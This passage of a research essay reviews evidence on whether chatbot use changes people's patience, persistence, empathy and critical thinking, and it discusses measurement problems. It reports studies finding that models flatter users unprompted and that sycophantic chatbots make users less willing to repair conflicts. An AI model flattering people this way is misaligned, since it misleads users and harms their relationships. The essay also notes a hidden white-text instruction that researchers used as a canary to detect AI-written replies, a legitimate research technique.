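But the discount rate k correlates only weakly with how people rate their own self-control and impulsiveness. Dreves, Blackhart and McBee (2020), in *Do behavioral measures of self-control assess construct-level variance?*, gave 191 students the monetary choices, the Self-Control Scale and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale. The questionnaires' correlations with k were −0.04 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. They also cite a meta-analysis in which delay tasks and self-reports correlated at 0.15. Measurement error can't explain much of the weakness of that correlation.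 If the tasks have a reliability of 0.67 and the questionnaires 0.80, correcting for error raises it only to about 0.20.

Larger studies support this. MacKillop, Weafer and colleagues (*The latent structure of impulsivity*, 2016) tested 1,252 young adults and found that choices about delayed rewards, the ability to stop a response and self-described impulsiveness were largely unrelated. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, 2019) gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires and found that the discounting tasks formed a separate group. So if chatbots raised people's k, we couldn't infer that they had also made people give up sooner, and an unchanged k would do little to rule that out.

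Some evidence suggests that chatbots briefly affect choices between money now and more money later. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, propose that AI makes people think of speed, which makes delays seem longer. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*, describes their experiments, in which participants imagined booking a holiday, asked either a human adviser or a chatbot for help, and waited twenty seconds for the reply. They then chose between 30 dollars now and 35 dollars in four weeks. More of the chatbot group chose the 30 dollars.

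The effect disappeared when participants heard that the chatbot took extra time on purpose. In other experiments, it disappeared when the reply came at once or when the later payment had a calendar date instead of a delay such as "one month". An effect that depends on how a delay is worded is more like a state than a disposition. Researchers who want to measure lasting change should therefore ask these questions well away from any chatbot session. They could also give calendar dates in half of the questions. If heavy users looked impatient only on the questions without dates, it would be more likely that a month feels longer to them than it used to.

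As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked discounting, or any other measure of tolerance for delay, in chatbot users over months or years. Li and colleagues used single sessions and imaginary purchases. The outcomes in the twelve-month panel in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* were loneliness and social connection. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people got chatbot answers after two, nine or twenty seconds, but it examined how the delay affects people's opinion of the answer (a short pause can make it seem more thoughtful). Adding 27 questions about money to an existing panel would be a cheap way to start measuring long-run changes in patience.

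### Staying calm with slow or difficult people

A person can save diligently for retirement and still snap at a slow cashier. The best-known questionnaire for the second kind of patience, staying calm when frustrated, is the psychologist Sarah Schnitker's 3-Factor Patience Scale, which gives separate scores for patience with other people, with long-lasting hardship and with daily hassles such as queues. The separate scores are useful here because someone who has got used to instant answers may come to hate queues while remaining as patient as ever with a confused colleague.

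The Quick Delay Questionnaire is narrower. It measures how much people dislike waiting and how much they discount delayed rewards. In *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire*, 42 adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder took it twice, two weeks apart, and the test-retest reliability of each part was 0.80. That is high enough for comparing groups, but two weeks is too short to show how stable the scores are over the years in which a chatbot might change them.

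Behavioural tests of patience with people are less well established than tests based on monetary choices. A researcher could ask participants to guide a stranger through a form by text message, with the stranger trained to reply slowly and misunderstand every third instruction. Raters who don't know how much each participant uses chatbots would count the sharp remarks and note when the participant gave up. Participants would have to believe that the stranger was human, since a heavy chatbot user may be curt with machines but kind to people. Ratings from colleagues would be a good complement, because most people are more patient when a researcher is watching.

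### Keeping at a hard task

The usual questionnaires for persistence include the eight-question Grit Scale and the thirteen-question Brief Self-Control Scale. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* includes both. The short form of the UPPS-P Impulsive Behavior Scale also has a "lack of perseverance" subscale. The classic behavioural measure is how long people work on an unsolvable puzzle before they stop. Dreves and colleagues gave students two such puzzles. On average, the students worked for 18.7 minutes on a list of anagrams and 12.2 minutes on a mathematics puzzle.

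Times on the two puzzles correlated at 0.38, perhaps partly because the tasks are very similar. Neither time was reliably related to the questionnaire scores. Another weakness of the anagrams is that 21% of the students were still working when the thirty-minute limit ran out. If chatbot use cut someone's persistence from sixty minutes to forty, she would score thirty both times. Unsolvable puzzles are also awkward to repeat, since participants may have found out that the first one had no solution, and anyone working at home can ask a chatbot whether a puzzle can be solved.

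Researchers can avoid the time limit by measuring effort discounting, in which people choose between a small reward for a little work and a larger reward for more work. The retest correlations in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* ranged from 0.43 to 0.73, so the measure is better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. A questionnaire is still worth including because Eisenberg and colleagues found that questionnaires predicted self-reported life outcomes moderately well, while tasks mostly didn't. Researchers couldn't tell from a drop in task scores alone whether anything had changed outside the laboratory.

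### What happens when people lose AI help

The most direct evidence on AI and persistence comes from the three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, which had 1,222 participants in total. In the first, the fraction experiment mentioned earlier, 354 people worked through fifteen problems online. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems but not for the last three. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The instructions stated that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Participants could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay didn't depend on the results.

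The AI group skipped more of the last three problems than the control group (0.20 against 0.11) and solved fewer of them (0.57 against 0.74). However, these figures exclude people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. The second rule was meant to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

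This could have a large effect on the results. If the AI group began with the same share of such people, about 44 of them stayed in. If those 44 skipped just under half of the last three problems and everyone else skipped as often as the control group, the AI group's average skip rate would be 0.20 even if the AI had no effect. The gap in solving is harder to explain this way, because those 44 people would have to have solved only about 3% of the problems.

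Liu and colleagues point out this problem, and their second experiment, with 667 people, addressed it. Everyone first tried three easy fractions without help, and the researchers removed those who solved none. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. Control participants also got a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The AI group again solved fewer problems (0.71 against 0.77). The difference in skipping was small (0.10 against 0.07) and, unlike the difference in problems solved, could have been due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 1,600 people in each group, rather than about 300, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

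The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with 168 of 201 people remaining after exclusions. The AI group answered a smaller share of the three test questions correctly than the control group (0.76 against 0.89) and skipped more (0.08 against 0.01). The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The difference in skipping was significant, and remained so when they dropped the two AI users with the lowest scores, but it rests on about twenty skipped or rushed questions in the AI group and a handful in the control group. The effect on persistence is not firmly established across tasks, because the effect on skipping appeared in only two of the three experiments, one of which had the exclusion problem. The effect on unaided performance appeared in all three.

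Liu and colleagues suspect that results in the second experiment differed by how people used the AI, which the overall figures don't show. Of the AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used the AI. Those who asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so this comparison isn't randomised, as the researchers acknowledge. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy fractions, but these were probably too easy to reveal much about motivation. People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had used AI help. This is probably because more capable or more motivated people chose to do without it. Similarly, people who wanted to finish quickly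 may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

### From one session to a disposition

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI help might make people skip more. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. And people who never struggle through a problem may not find out what they can do unaided. Either effect could grow into a lasting tendency, but several more ordinary explanations could also account for skipping after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes.

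The participants may simply have been annoyed at losing a tool that did the work for them. Removing the control group's sidebar was a weak control for this, since few people will have missed three solutions they had already read. A second test the next day, with no AI at any point, would help separate annoyance from a more lasting change, because the annoyance should have worn off by then. Measuring patience with monetary choices might also help, since Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that stress didn't alter these choices, though stress is not quite the same as annoyance.

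Another possible explanation is that the AI group had less practice. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as independent of ability because wrong answers carried no penalty, but someone who has no idea how to divide fractions has little reason to type in a guess. One of the three test problems had also appeared earlier in the session, so control participants had already tried it on their own. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a persistence task that neither group had practised, such as anagrams after fractions. If the AI group also gave up sooner on the anagrams, a lack of practice with fractions could not be the reason.

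The objection that lower persistence is rational adaptation is broader, because it applies to years of use as well as to a single session. Someone with reliable help nearby should stop sooner, as in the example of Ruth's two-minute chatbot. In the experiments, the AI was missing only for "some problems", so participants could reasonably expect it to return. Waiting for it would not have solved a skipped problem, since the instructions included no promise of a second attempt. But a person who expects to have AI whenever she meets a fraction has less reason to practise fractions. Participants had no money at stake, so practice was one of their few reasons to try.

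Researchers could test this by making it clear that the help will not return and paying for correct answers. Suppose a problem takes two minutes, a participant has an 80% chance of solving it, and she values her time at 15 dollars an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues report paying. Trying costs her 50 cents' worth of time. Without a bonus, she has little reason to try. With a one-dollar bonus, trying earns her 80 cents on average, so she should try. If the AI group skips more without the bonus but not with it, its members have probably adapted sensibly. If they still skip more with the bonus, the objection is much weaker.

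They might also be following the sensible rule with a mistaken belief. If the same participant thinks her chance is only 40%, trying seems worth 40 cents, so she skips. We would expect this if AI users don't find out what they can do alone. To check, researchers can ask people before each problem how likely they are to solve it, and compare the answers with how often people succeed when they have to try. The distinction matters in practice because a few successes might be enough to correct a mistaken belief.

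A sensible adaptation could still become a disposition. Ruth may have had a good reason to stop after ten minutes at her desk, but after two years of doing so she may also stop after ten minutes on the crossword, where asking a chatbot would defeat the purpose. If so, she has become less persistent.

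## Measuring empathy and expectations of other people

Someone can stay calm with a confused colleague without understanding why he is confused. Understanding him takes empathy, which psychologists divide into several parts. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) list cognitive empathy (understanding another person's perspective), affective empathy (sharing their feelings) and motivational empathy (wanting to act on those feelings) in *SENSE-7*, a study of how office workers judge the empathy of chatbots. To measure change, it helps to split the motivational part into concern for the person and willingness to make the effort.

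Suppose Ruth's brother loses his job. She might realize that shame is a bigger problem for him than money, feel some of that shame herself, want things to go better for him, and listen to him all evening although she is tired. After two years of using a chatbot, she could have lost any one of these responses and kept the others.

### An instrument for each part

The best-known questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980. It has 28 statements in four sets of seven. One set covers perspective-taking, including a statement about finding it difficult "to see things from the other guy's point of view", and another covers concern for others. The other two are about getting absorbed in fiction and feeling distressed in emergencies. Neither is a good measure of sharing someone's feelings, since a person can panic at the sight of a car crash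 without feeling what the driver feels. None of the four sets measures effort.

Empathic accuracy tasks test perspective-taking directly. A speaker is filmed talking about something that happened to her, then watches the film and rates how she felt at each moment. Participants watch the same film and rate how they think she felt. In a common version, a participant's score is the correlation between the two series of ratings. If the speaker's ratings are 2, 3, 6, 7 and 5, and a participant guesses 3, 3, 5, 6 and 5, the correlation is 0.97. Another participant who guesses 1, 1, 3, 4 and 3 gets the same score, even though he thought she was much less happy than she was, because the correlation depends on whether his guesses rise and fall with her ratings and ignores how far off they are overall. The task also doesn't measure whether participants care about the speaker, and someone who reads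 people well in order to cheat them might score highly.

Researchers can use the same films to measure shared feeling by asking participants to rate their own emotions as they watch. The more closely their ratings follow the speaker's, the more they seem to share her feelings. However, the ratings can also match because a story about a funeral reminds a participant of his own father and makes him sad, or because participants report what they think they ought to feel.

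To measure willingness to make the effort to empathise, the psychologist Daryl Cameron and colleagues developed a task in which people repeatedly choose between two decks of cards showing photographs of people. One deck asks participants to describe the person's appearance, and the other asks them to feel what the person feels. The score is how often they choose to empathise. With 40 choices, the score of a person who picks the empathy deck 35% of the time will vary by about 7.5 percentage points between sessions through chance alone, so it would have to shift by about 21 points to count as a reliable change. The task is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to tracking individuals. It also uses photographs of strangers, and someone who avoids empathising with them may still make the effort for a sibling.

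Researchers can observe whether people help others to see whether their concern leads to action. They might give participants a small payment and ask whether they would donate some of it, or have someone ask for ten minutes of their time as they leave. Concern is hard to fake in these tests because helping means giving up money or time. But people also help out of guilt or because somebody is watching, and a caring person in a hurry may refuse. A single yes or no is also a very noisy measure of a disposition, and participants are likely to recognise the situation if the test is repeated.

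### How well people judge their own empathy

Suh and colleagues point out that most psychological scales ask people to describe themselves. In 2019, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld pooled studies that had compared people's ratings of their own empathy with tests of how well they understand others. Self-rated cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about 0.10. At that correlation, someone in the top half for self-rated empathy has about a 53% chance of being in the top half on the test, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

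Measurement error explains only a little of the weak correlation between questionnaires and tests. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.80 and the tests 0.60, correcting for error would raise the correlation to only about 0.14. A better explanation is that tests measure what people can do when a researcher asks them to try, while questionnaires measure what people think they usually do. Someone who is very good at reading other people but seldom tries to may therefore score high on a test and low on a questionnaire.

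A study of chatbot users needs both questionnaires and tests of empathy. If users' questionnaire scores fell but their test scores didn't, they might be making less effort or judging themselves more harshly. If only their test scores fell, they might have lost an ability without noticing. Kumar and colleagues found a mismatch between people's self-rated empathy and the empathy they expressed in an experiment where they comforted a chatbot.

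### Raising the standard or setting an example

People who worry about chatbots and empathy usually have two mechanisms in mind, both described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. First, a flattering chatbot makes people feel understood without the usual work of explaining themselves, listening in return and risking embarrassment, which can "raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". Second, if people have fewer or shallower conversations with each other, they may get worse at taking another's perspective.

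These mechanisms predict different results. A man with a higher standard would rate his sister as less understanding, but he could understand her as well as before. A man who was out of practice would do worse on an empathic accuracy task, however he rated his sister.

Zhang (2025) takes the opposing view in *GPT is all you need*, arguing that chatbots teach people to communicate well. The argument rests on social learning theory, which holds that people pick up behaviour by observing it. Zhang reasons that chatbots communicate clearly and adaptively, so users may unconsciously adopt this style and carry it into conversations with people. Zhang calls this speculative and offers no data on whether it happens.

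There is better evidence for a version in which people rehearse. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Ashish Sharma and colleagues gave half of 300 volunteers from an online peer-support platform AI suggestions for making their replies more empathic. Those replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy than the other half's, and 38.9% higher among people who said they found it difficult to give support. But the suggestions were on screen as people wrote, so the trial measured how well they write with help. Kumar and colleagues' more recent experiment is closer to a test of learning, because an AI coach trained people with personal feedback for conversations they then had to handle themselves.

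Neither experiment resembles the way most people use a chatbot for personal matters, because the volunteers were practising listening. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an argument with his sister is being listened to, and he gets no practice or feedback on how well he listens to her. He may still learn from the chatbot's example, as patients might from a good therapist. So a purpose-built coach could improve people's empathy while a companion chatbot made it worse. Both views could even be right about the same person, if he learned to write kinder messages but became more disappointed with the replies.

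### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the idea about standards, in five experiments with 3,075 people in total. They first asked what kinds of support people wanted. People considered emotional support much more important when it came from someone close to them than when it came from AI (d = 0.77). Yet those who discussed a problem with a flattering chatbot rated its emotional support well above that of a neutral one (d = 0.54).

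In the third experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally go to about it. They then discussed the problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

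These are predictions, and they may be wrong. To check them, researchers could have each pair talk and then ask both people how much effort it took. If the flattering group had expected too much trouble, one good conversation might correct their expectations. If they did find it harder to be understood, perhaps because they explained less or lost patience sooner, the effect would be more serious. The other person's account would help distinguish these two cases.

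In the fourth experiment, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot each had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because models tend to flatter users even without being told to, the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

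The table compares the flattering group with the neutral group. A positive d means that the flattering group scored higher.

| Outcome | d | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask AI, relative to close friends and family, for advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
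| Intellectual humility (being ready to admit one may be wrong) | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

On the 7-point scale, satisfaction averaged 5.51 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If the scores had a bell-shaped distribution, the average person in the neutral group would be more satisfied than about 58% of the flattering group. The difference is small, but participants had only twelve conversations, and the chatbots did not remember earlier ones. However, the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep, so people who mostly ask chatbots about recipes would probably be affected less.

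The experiment doesn't show whether the flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends than they would have been with no chatbot. The researchers measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. If people without a chatbot would have scored 5.70, flattery lowered satisfaction. If they would have scored 5.51, flattery made no difference and three weeks with a neutral chatbot made people more satisfied. The second possibility seems less likely to me, but surveying the group without a chatbot every week would have settled the question.

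Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the result to participants comparing other people with their chatbot. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and in the researchers' statistical model this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. If they are right, participants judged the same friends by a higher standard, which is a response shift. This would also explain why people spent as much time with others as before. But the study randomized which chatbot people used, not how large their gap was. Someone who quarrelled with her friends that week would feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whichever chatbot she had. The gap and satisfaction could therefore be correlated even if nobody compared friends with chatbots.

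Most of these outcomes concern the empathy that participants receive. The researchers came closest to measuring the empathy that participants give in a further experiment with 1,099 people. It tested a rival explanation for the drop in satisfaction, that people who discuss a conflict with a flattering chatbot might come away thinking worse of the other person. After one conversation, however, the flattering group neither blamed the other person more than the neutral group did nor took that person's perspective less. If half the participants talked to each chatbot, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.17, so it would probably have detected any effect that wasn't small. It can't rule out a loss of practice, which would take much longer than one conversation.

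### Willingness to repair a conflict

Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right.

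In one experiment, participants spent eight rounds of conversation discussing a real conflict from their past. The Decoder shows two of these chats, both about a user who had not invited a sibling to something. The flattering model approved of the decision. The other model called it unjustified and pressed the user to consider the sibling's point of view.

That contrast may explain much of the disagreement with Ibrahim and colleagues, whose chatbot took no side. Suppose people who talk to no chatbot rate their willingness to apologise at 4 out of 7. The experiment would find a one-point gap if the flattering model left that rating at 4 and the critical model raised it to 5, or if the flattering model lowered it to 3 and the critical model left it at 4. Flattery does harm only in the second case. In an exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint, the flattering replies mentioned the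 other person and that person's perspective less often, which could mean that the flattering model narrowed people's view or that the critical model widened it.

Perspective-taking and willingness to apologise are also different outcomes. A woman may understand how hurt her brother is after a quarrel and still see no reason to apologise, because a chatbot has persuaded her that she was right. Her unwillingness would then follow from a belief about that one quarrel. To find out whether her disposition had changed, researchers would need to ask about a new conflict she had never discussed with a chatbot. They could also ask her brother, some weeks later, whether she had called him.

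### Carry-over of manners from machines to people

In August 2026, news outlets reported that customer-service chatbots might be making people more like robots. The University of Birmingham press release behind these reports, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, states that researchers have "found" that human-like robots can reshape how consumers see themselves. But the underlying paper, by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues, involved no tests on customers. It is entirely theoretical, as Nield (2026) explains in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*.

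Ozturkcan and colleagues propose that people gradually adapt to what a machine can process and drop their quirks. According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), they suggest testing whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI. These changes are distinct from a loss of empathy, because a customer could change in all these ways and still be as kind as ever to a human agent on the phone.

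The best evidence on the treatment of employees comes from older experiments with robots. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) showed 195 people a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group (d = 0.38).

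Kim and McGill propose that when a machine seems to have feelings, people put it in the same category as humans and come to see human minds as more like the machine's lesser one. They tested this with 451 more people. When the robot was described as having ordinary abilities, those who saw it dance rated other people as less human than those who saw it do parkour. The effect reversed when the description added X-ray and thermal vision. This counts against the idea that people simply look down on humans when machines outperform them, because the more powerful robot should then have had the worse effect. Still, watching a short video is very different from months of conversation, and people who support a harsh policy in a survey may not treat others harshly.

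Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came closer to observing behaviour. They had American supervisors work with ChatGPT and told them to praise it, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Each supervisor was then asked to answer, without using AI, an email from a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a critical testing step for a new product. To detect replies written with AI, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and discarded the 19 replies that contained it. In the remaining 151 replies, supervisors who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38, d of about 0.70).

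The effect is large, but the reported difference is between blame and praise, so it may have arisen because praising ChatGPT made people kinder, not because blaming it made them harsher. The supervisors were also following instructions, and they wrote the email soon afterwards. A bad mood, or a sense that the study was about telling people off, could produce the same result, and either could fade within hours.

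Users are rarely openly hostile in ordinary use, at least with general assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers about 250,000 conversations, found that users were rude in 0.9%, polite in 5.6%, and blunt in 81.5%. Blunt users gave terse commands without a "please" or any acknowledgement of the reply. If users' manners with AI carry over to people, bluntness is a more likely problem than hostility. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster in sessions with AI than in sessions between humans, though the decline was slower when the AI had a human-like avatar.

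People may speak bluntly to chatbots without becoming blunter with other people, just as they already adjust their speech to different listeners. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which users were direct with AI and saved softer wording for human partners. To test whether this separation holds, researchers would need to compare messages people sent to colleagues before and after months of chatbot use, with raters who don't know which are which. They should compare messages to the same colleagues, because people also get blunter as they get to know each other.

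### The parts of empathy that remain untested

The experiments cover the four parts of empathy very unevenly.

| Study | Closest part of empathy | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | None directly | Satisfaction with others and feeling understood by them |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Perspective-taking | Perspective-taking and blame in a conflict |
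| Cheng and colleagues | Concern | Stated willingness to repair a conflict |
| Kim and McGill | Concern | Support for harsh treatment of employees |
| Bernays and colleagues | Concern | Tone of one email to a fictional subordinate |
| Sharma and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues | Perspective-taking and concern, as expressed in writing | Empathy of supportive messages |

None of these studies measured whether people share another's feelings, or whether they choose to empathise when they could do something easier. The second omission matters more because the opposing views predict opposite results. Heavy users should pick the empathy deck less often than they used to if chatbots get people used to being understood without doing any work in return, and more often if chatbots make good listening easier by example. The task takes a few minutes and involves no chatbot, so Ibrahim and colleagues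 could have given it to all four of their groups in the first and last surveys.

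## Measuring reasoning habits

As with empathy, people's ability to reason may differ from their inclination to do it. Suppose a supplier sends Ruth a contract with a discount that expires after six months. She may be unable to work out what it will cost over two years, or she may be able to but not bother. Or she may paste the contract into a chatbot because a tax return is due at five o'clock, and read the next contract herself. Handing over one task is therefore weak evidence of a change in either ability or inclination.

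*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which thinking skills and dispositions correlated only moderately, so an exam of thinking skills is a poor substitute for a measure of disposition. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem from a student who becomes generally unwilling to think coursework through. Concerns about years of chatbot use are mostly about that general unwillingness.

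### Instruments for inclination and ability

| Instrument | Sample item or task | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition scale | "I would prefer complex to simple problems" | Enjoying effortful thought |
| Actively open-minded thinking scale | "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" | Valuing evidence against one's own view |
| Critical Thinking Disposition Scale | "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements" | Openness to other views and scepticism about claims |
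| Cognitive Reflection Test | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | Stopping to question a tempting answer, and being able to correct it |
| Checking task | A page of finished sums, some of them wrong, with a calculator beside it | Checking before accepting |

The Need for Cognition scale, which John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published in 1982, measures how much people enjoy thinking. Its common short version has 18 statements. None of them mentions technology, so researchers can use the same wording before and after someone starts using a chatbot. But people who enjoy thinking don't always do it when it matters, so someone who loves chess problems might score high and still sign contracts without reading them.

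Many statements about actively open-minded thinking describe how people ought to think. A chatbot user could therefore keep endorsing the ideal after they stop following it.

The Critical Thinking Disposition Scale, which Zuin and Donadel used with Italian students, comes closer to measuring conduct, but using chatbots can change people's answers without changing their disposition. Someone who now checks three chatbot answers a day because chatbots sometimes invent sources has good reason to agree more strongly that he usually checks information, even though he may trust his newspaper as much as before.

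*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a separate scale for critical thinking while using AI, on the grounds that general tests predate AI and miss problems such as fluent but inaccurate answers. Such a scale may well be better for measuring how carefully people use chatbots, but it can't show whether a change carries over to situations where they aren't using one.

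The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, has three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Solving the problem takes both the inclination to doubt the first answer and enough arithmetic to find the right one, so a low score could reflect a lack of either.

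The test is hard to reuse because a person who already knows an answer doesn't have to resist the tempting wrong one. With only three problems, one remembered answer is worth a third of the scale, or about one standard deviation in most samples. If a fifth of participants learned one answer between two waves, the average would rise by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Retaking the test seems to distort scores less. In 2018, Andrew Meyer and colleagues reported that people who took it repeatedly online gained only about 0.02 correct answers each time. The greater risk is that participants look up the problems or read about them, since the bat-and-ball problem has appeared in best-selling books. Researchers should therefore write new problems for each wave.

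Watching whether people check an answer avoids relying on their descriptions of themselves, but checking less can be a sensible adaptation, as can giving up sooner. If a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and a missed error wastes an hour, then checking saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. Someone may therefore be right to stop checking a chatbot after its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. A checking task should use a source that hasn't become more reliable over the years, such as a restaurant bill or a colleague's notes.

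Researchers also have to observe what people do before they accept an answer. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who uses AI text unedited may have thought carefully and decided it needed no changes.

### What surveys of AI users measure

The weakest evidence comes from surveys that question people once. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks in total. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and rated how much effort various kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks and said that thinking generally took less effort with AI.

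As Akgun and Toker (2026) explain in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, people who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it, or to judge the AI's output, were more likely to report it. General trust in AI made no reliable difference.

None of these answers measures a habit outside AI use. Ruth could truthfully have reported "much less effort" on her first day with the chatbot, before it could have changed her. She could give the same answer two years later, whether or not she had stopped thinking for herself. To detect a change, researchers would have to ask more than once about tasks done without AI.

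Lee and colleagues included a questionnaire on people's general tendency to reflect on their work, which they treat as a rough measure of the disposition to think critically. More reflective people reported critical thinking with AI more often. But the researchers measured this tendency only once, as a predictor of how people worked with AI, so their data can't show whether AI changed it.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked about habits more directly in a survey of 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students whose AI use was more routine reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. Each additional standard deviation of use predicted scores on these measures that were 0.66, 0.41 and 0.21 standard deviations lower, respectively.

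These would be large effects if AI use had caused them. But the questions were about coursework, which many students now do partly with AI. As with Ruth's averaged ratings of her persistence, a student's score could fall just because she did more of the work with a chatbot, even if she reflected as much as ever when working without one.

Reflection scores were also more closely related to trust in AI than to critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues report a ratio that estimates how strongly two scales would be related without measurement error. It was 0.84 for reflection and trust in AI, 0.66 for reflection and critical thinking, and 0.07 for critical thinking and need for understanding. If the scales for reflection, critical thinking and need for understanding measured one general habit of engaging with ideas, they should be more closely related to each other than to trust in AI. Perhaps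 students who dislike AI also like to describe themselves as careful thinkers, which would exaggerate the link between these scores and AI use.

A single survey also cannot show whether the disposition or the AI use came first, because either order would produce the same correlation. Zuin and Donadel used the same critical-thinking scale and treated the disposition as a cause of how students use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues treated it as an effect of AI use, though they acknowledge that they can report only associations.

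The link was weaker in *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students and Its Association With Critical Thinking*, by Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026). Among 695 Indian medical students who used AI, dependence on it had a correlation of −0.25 with critical-thinking disposition. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, each extra point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a critical-thinking scale that runs from 20 to 100. Part of this small difference may arise because the dependence scale includes perceived declines in academic performance. In *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, Wei and Wang (2026) spread their questions over three waves but measured each variable only once, so their study can't show change either.

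### Trials that take the tool away

Randomised trials give much better evidence about causes. The largest discussed here, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot built on GPT-4, with a version designed to protect learning, or with only their books and notes. Each of the four 90-minute sessions ended with an exam that pupils took without any help.

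The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17%. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports an exam loss of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The control group's standard deviation was 0.277, so the effect size d is about −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to −0.04. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

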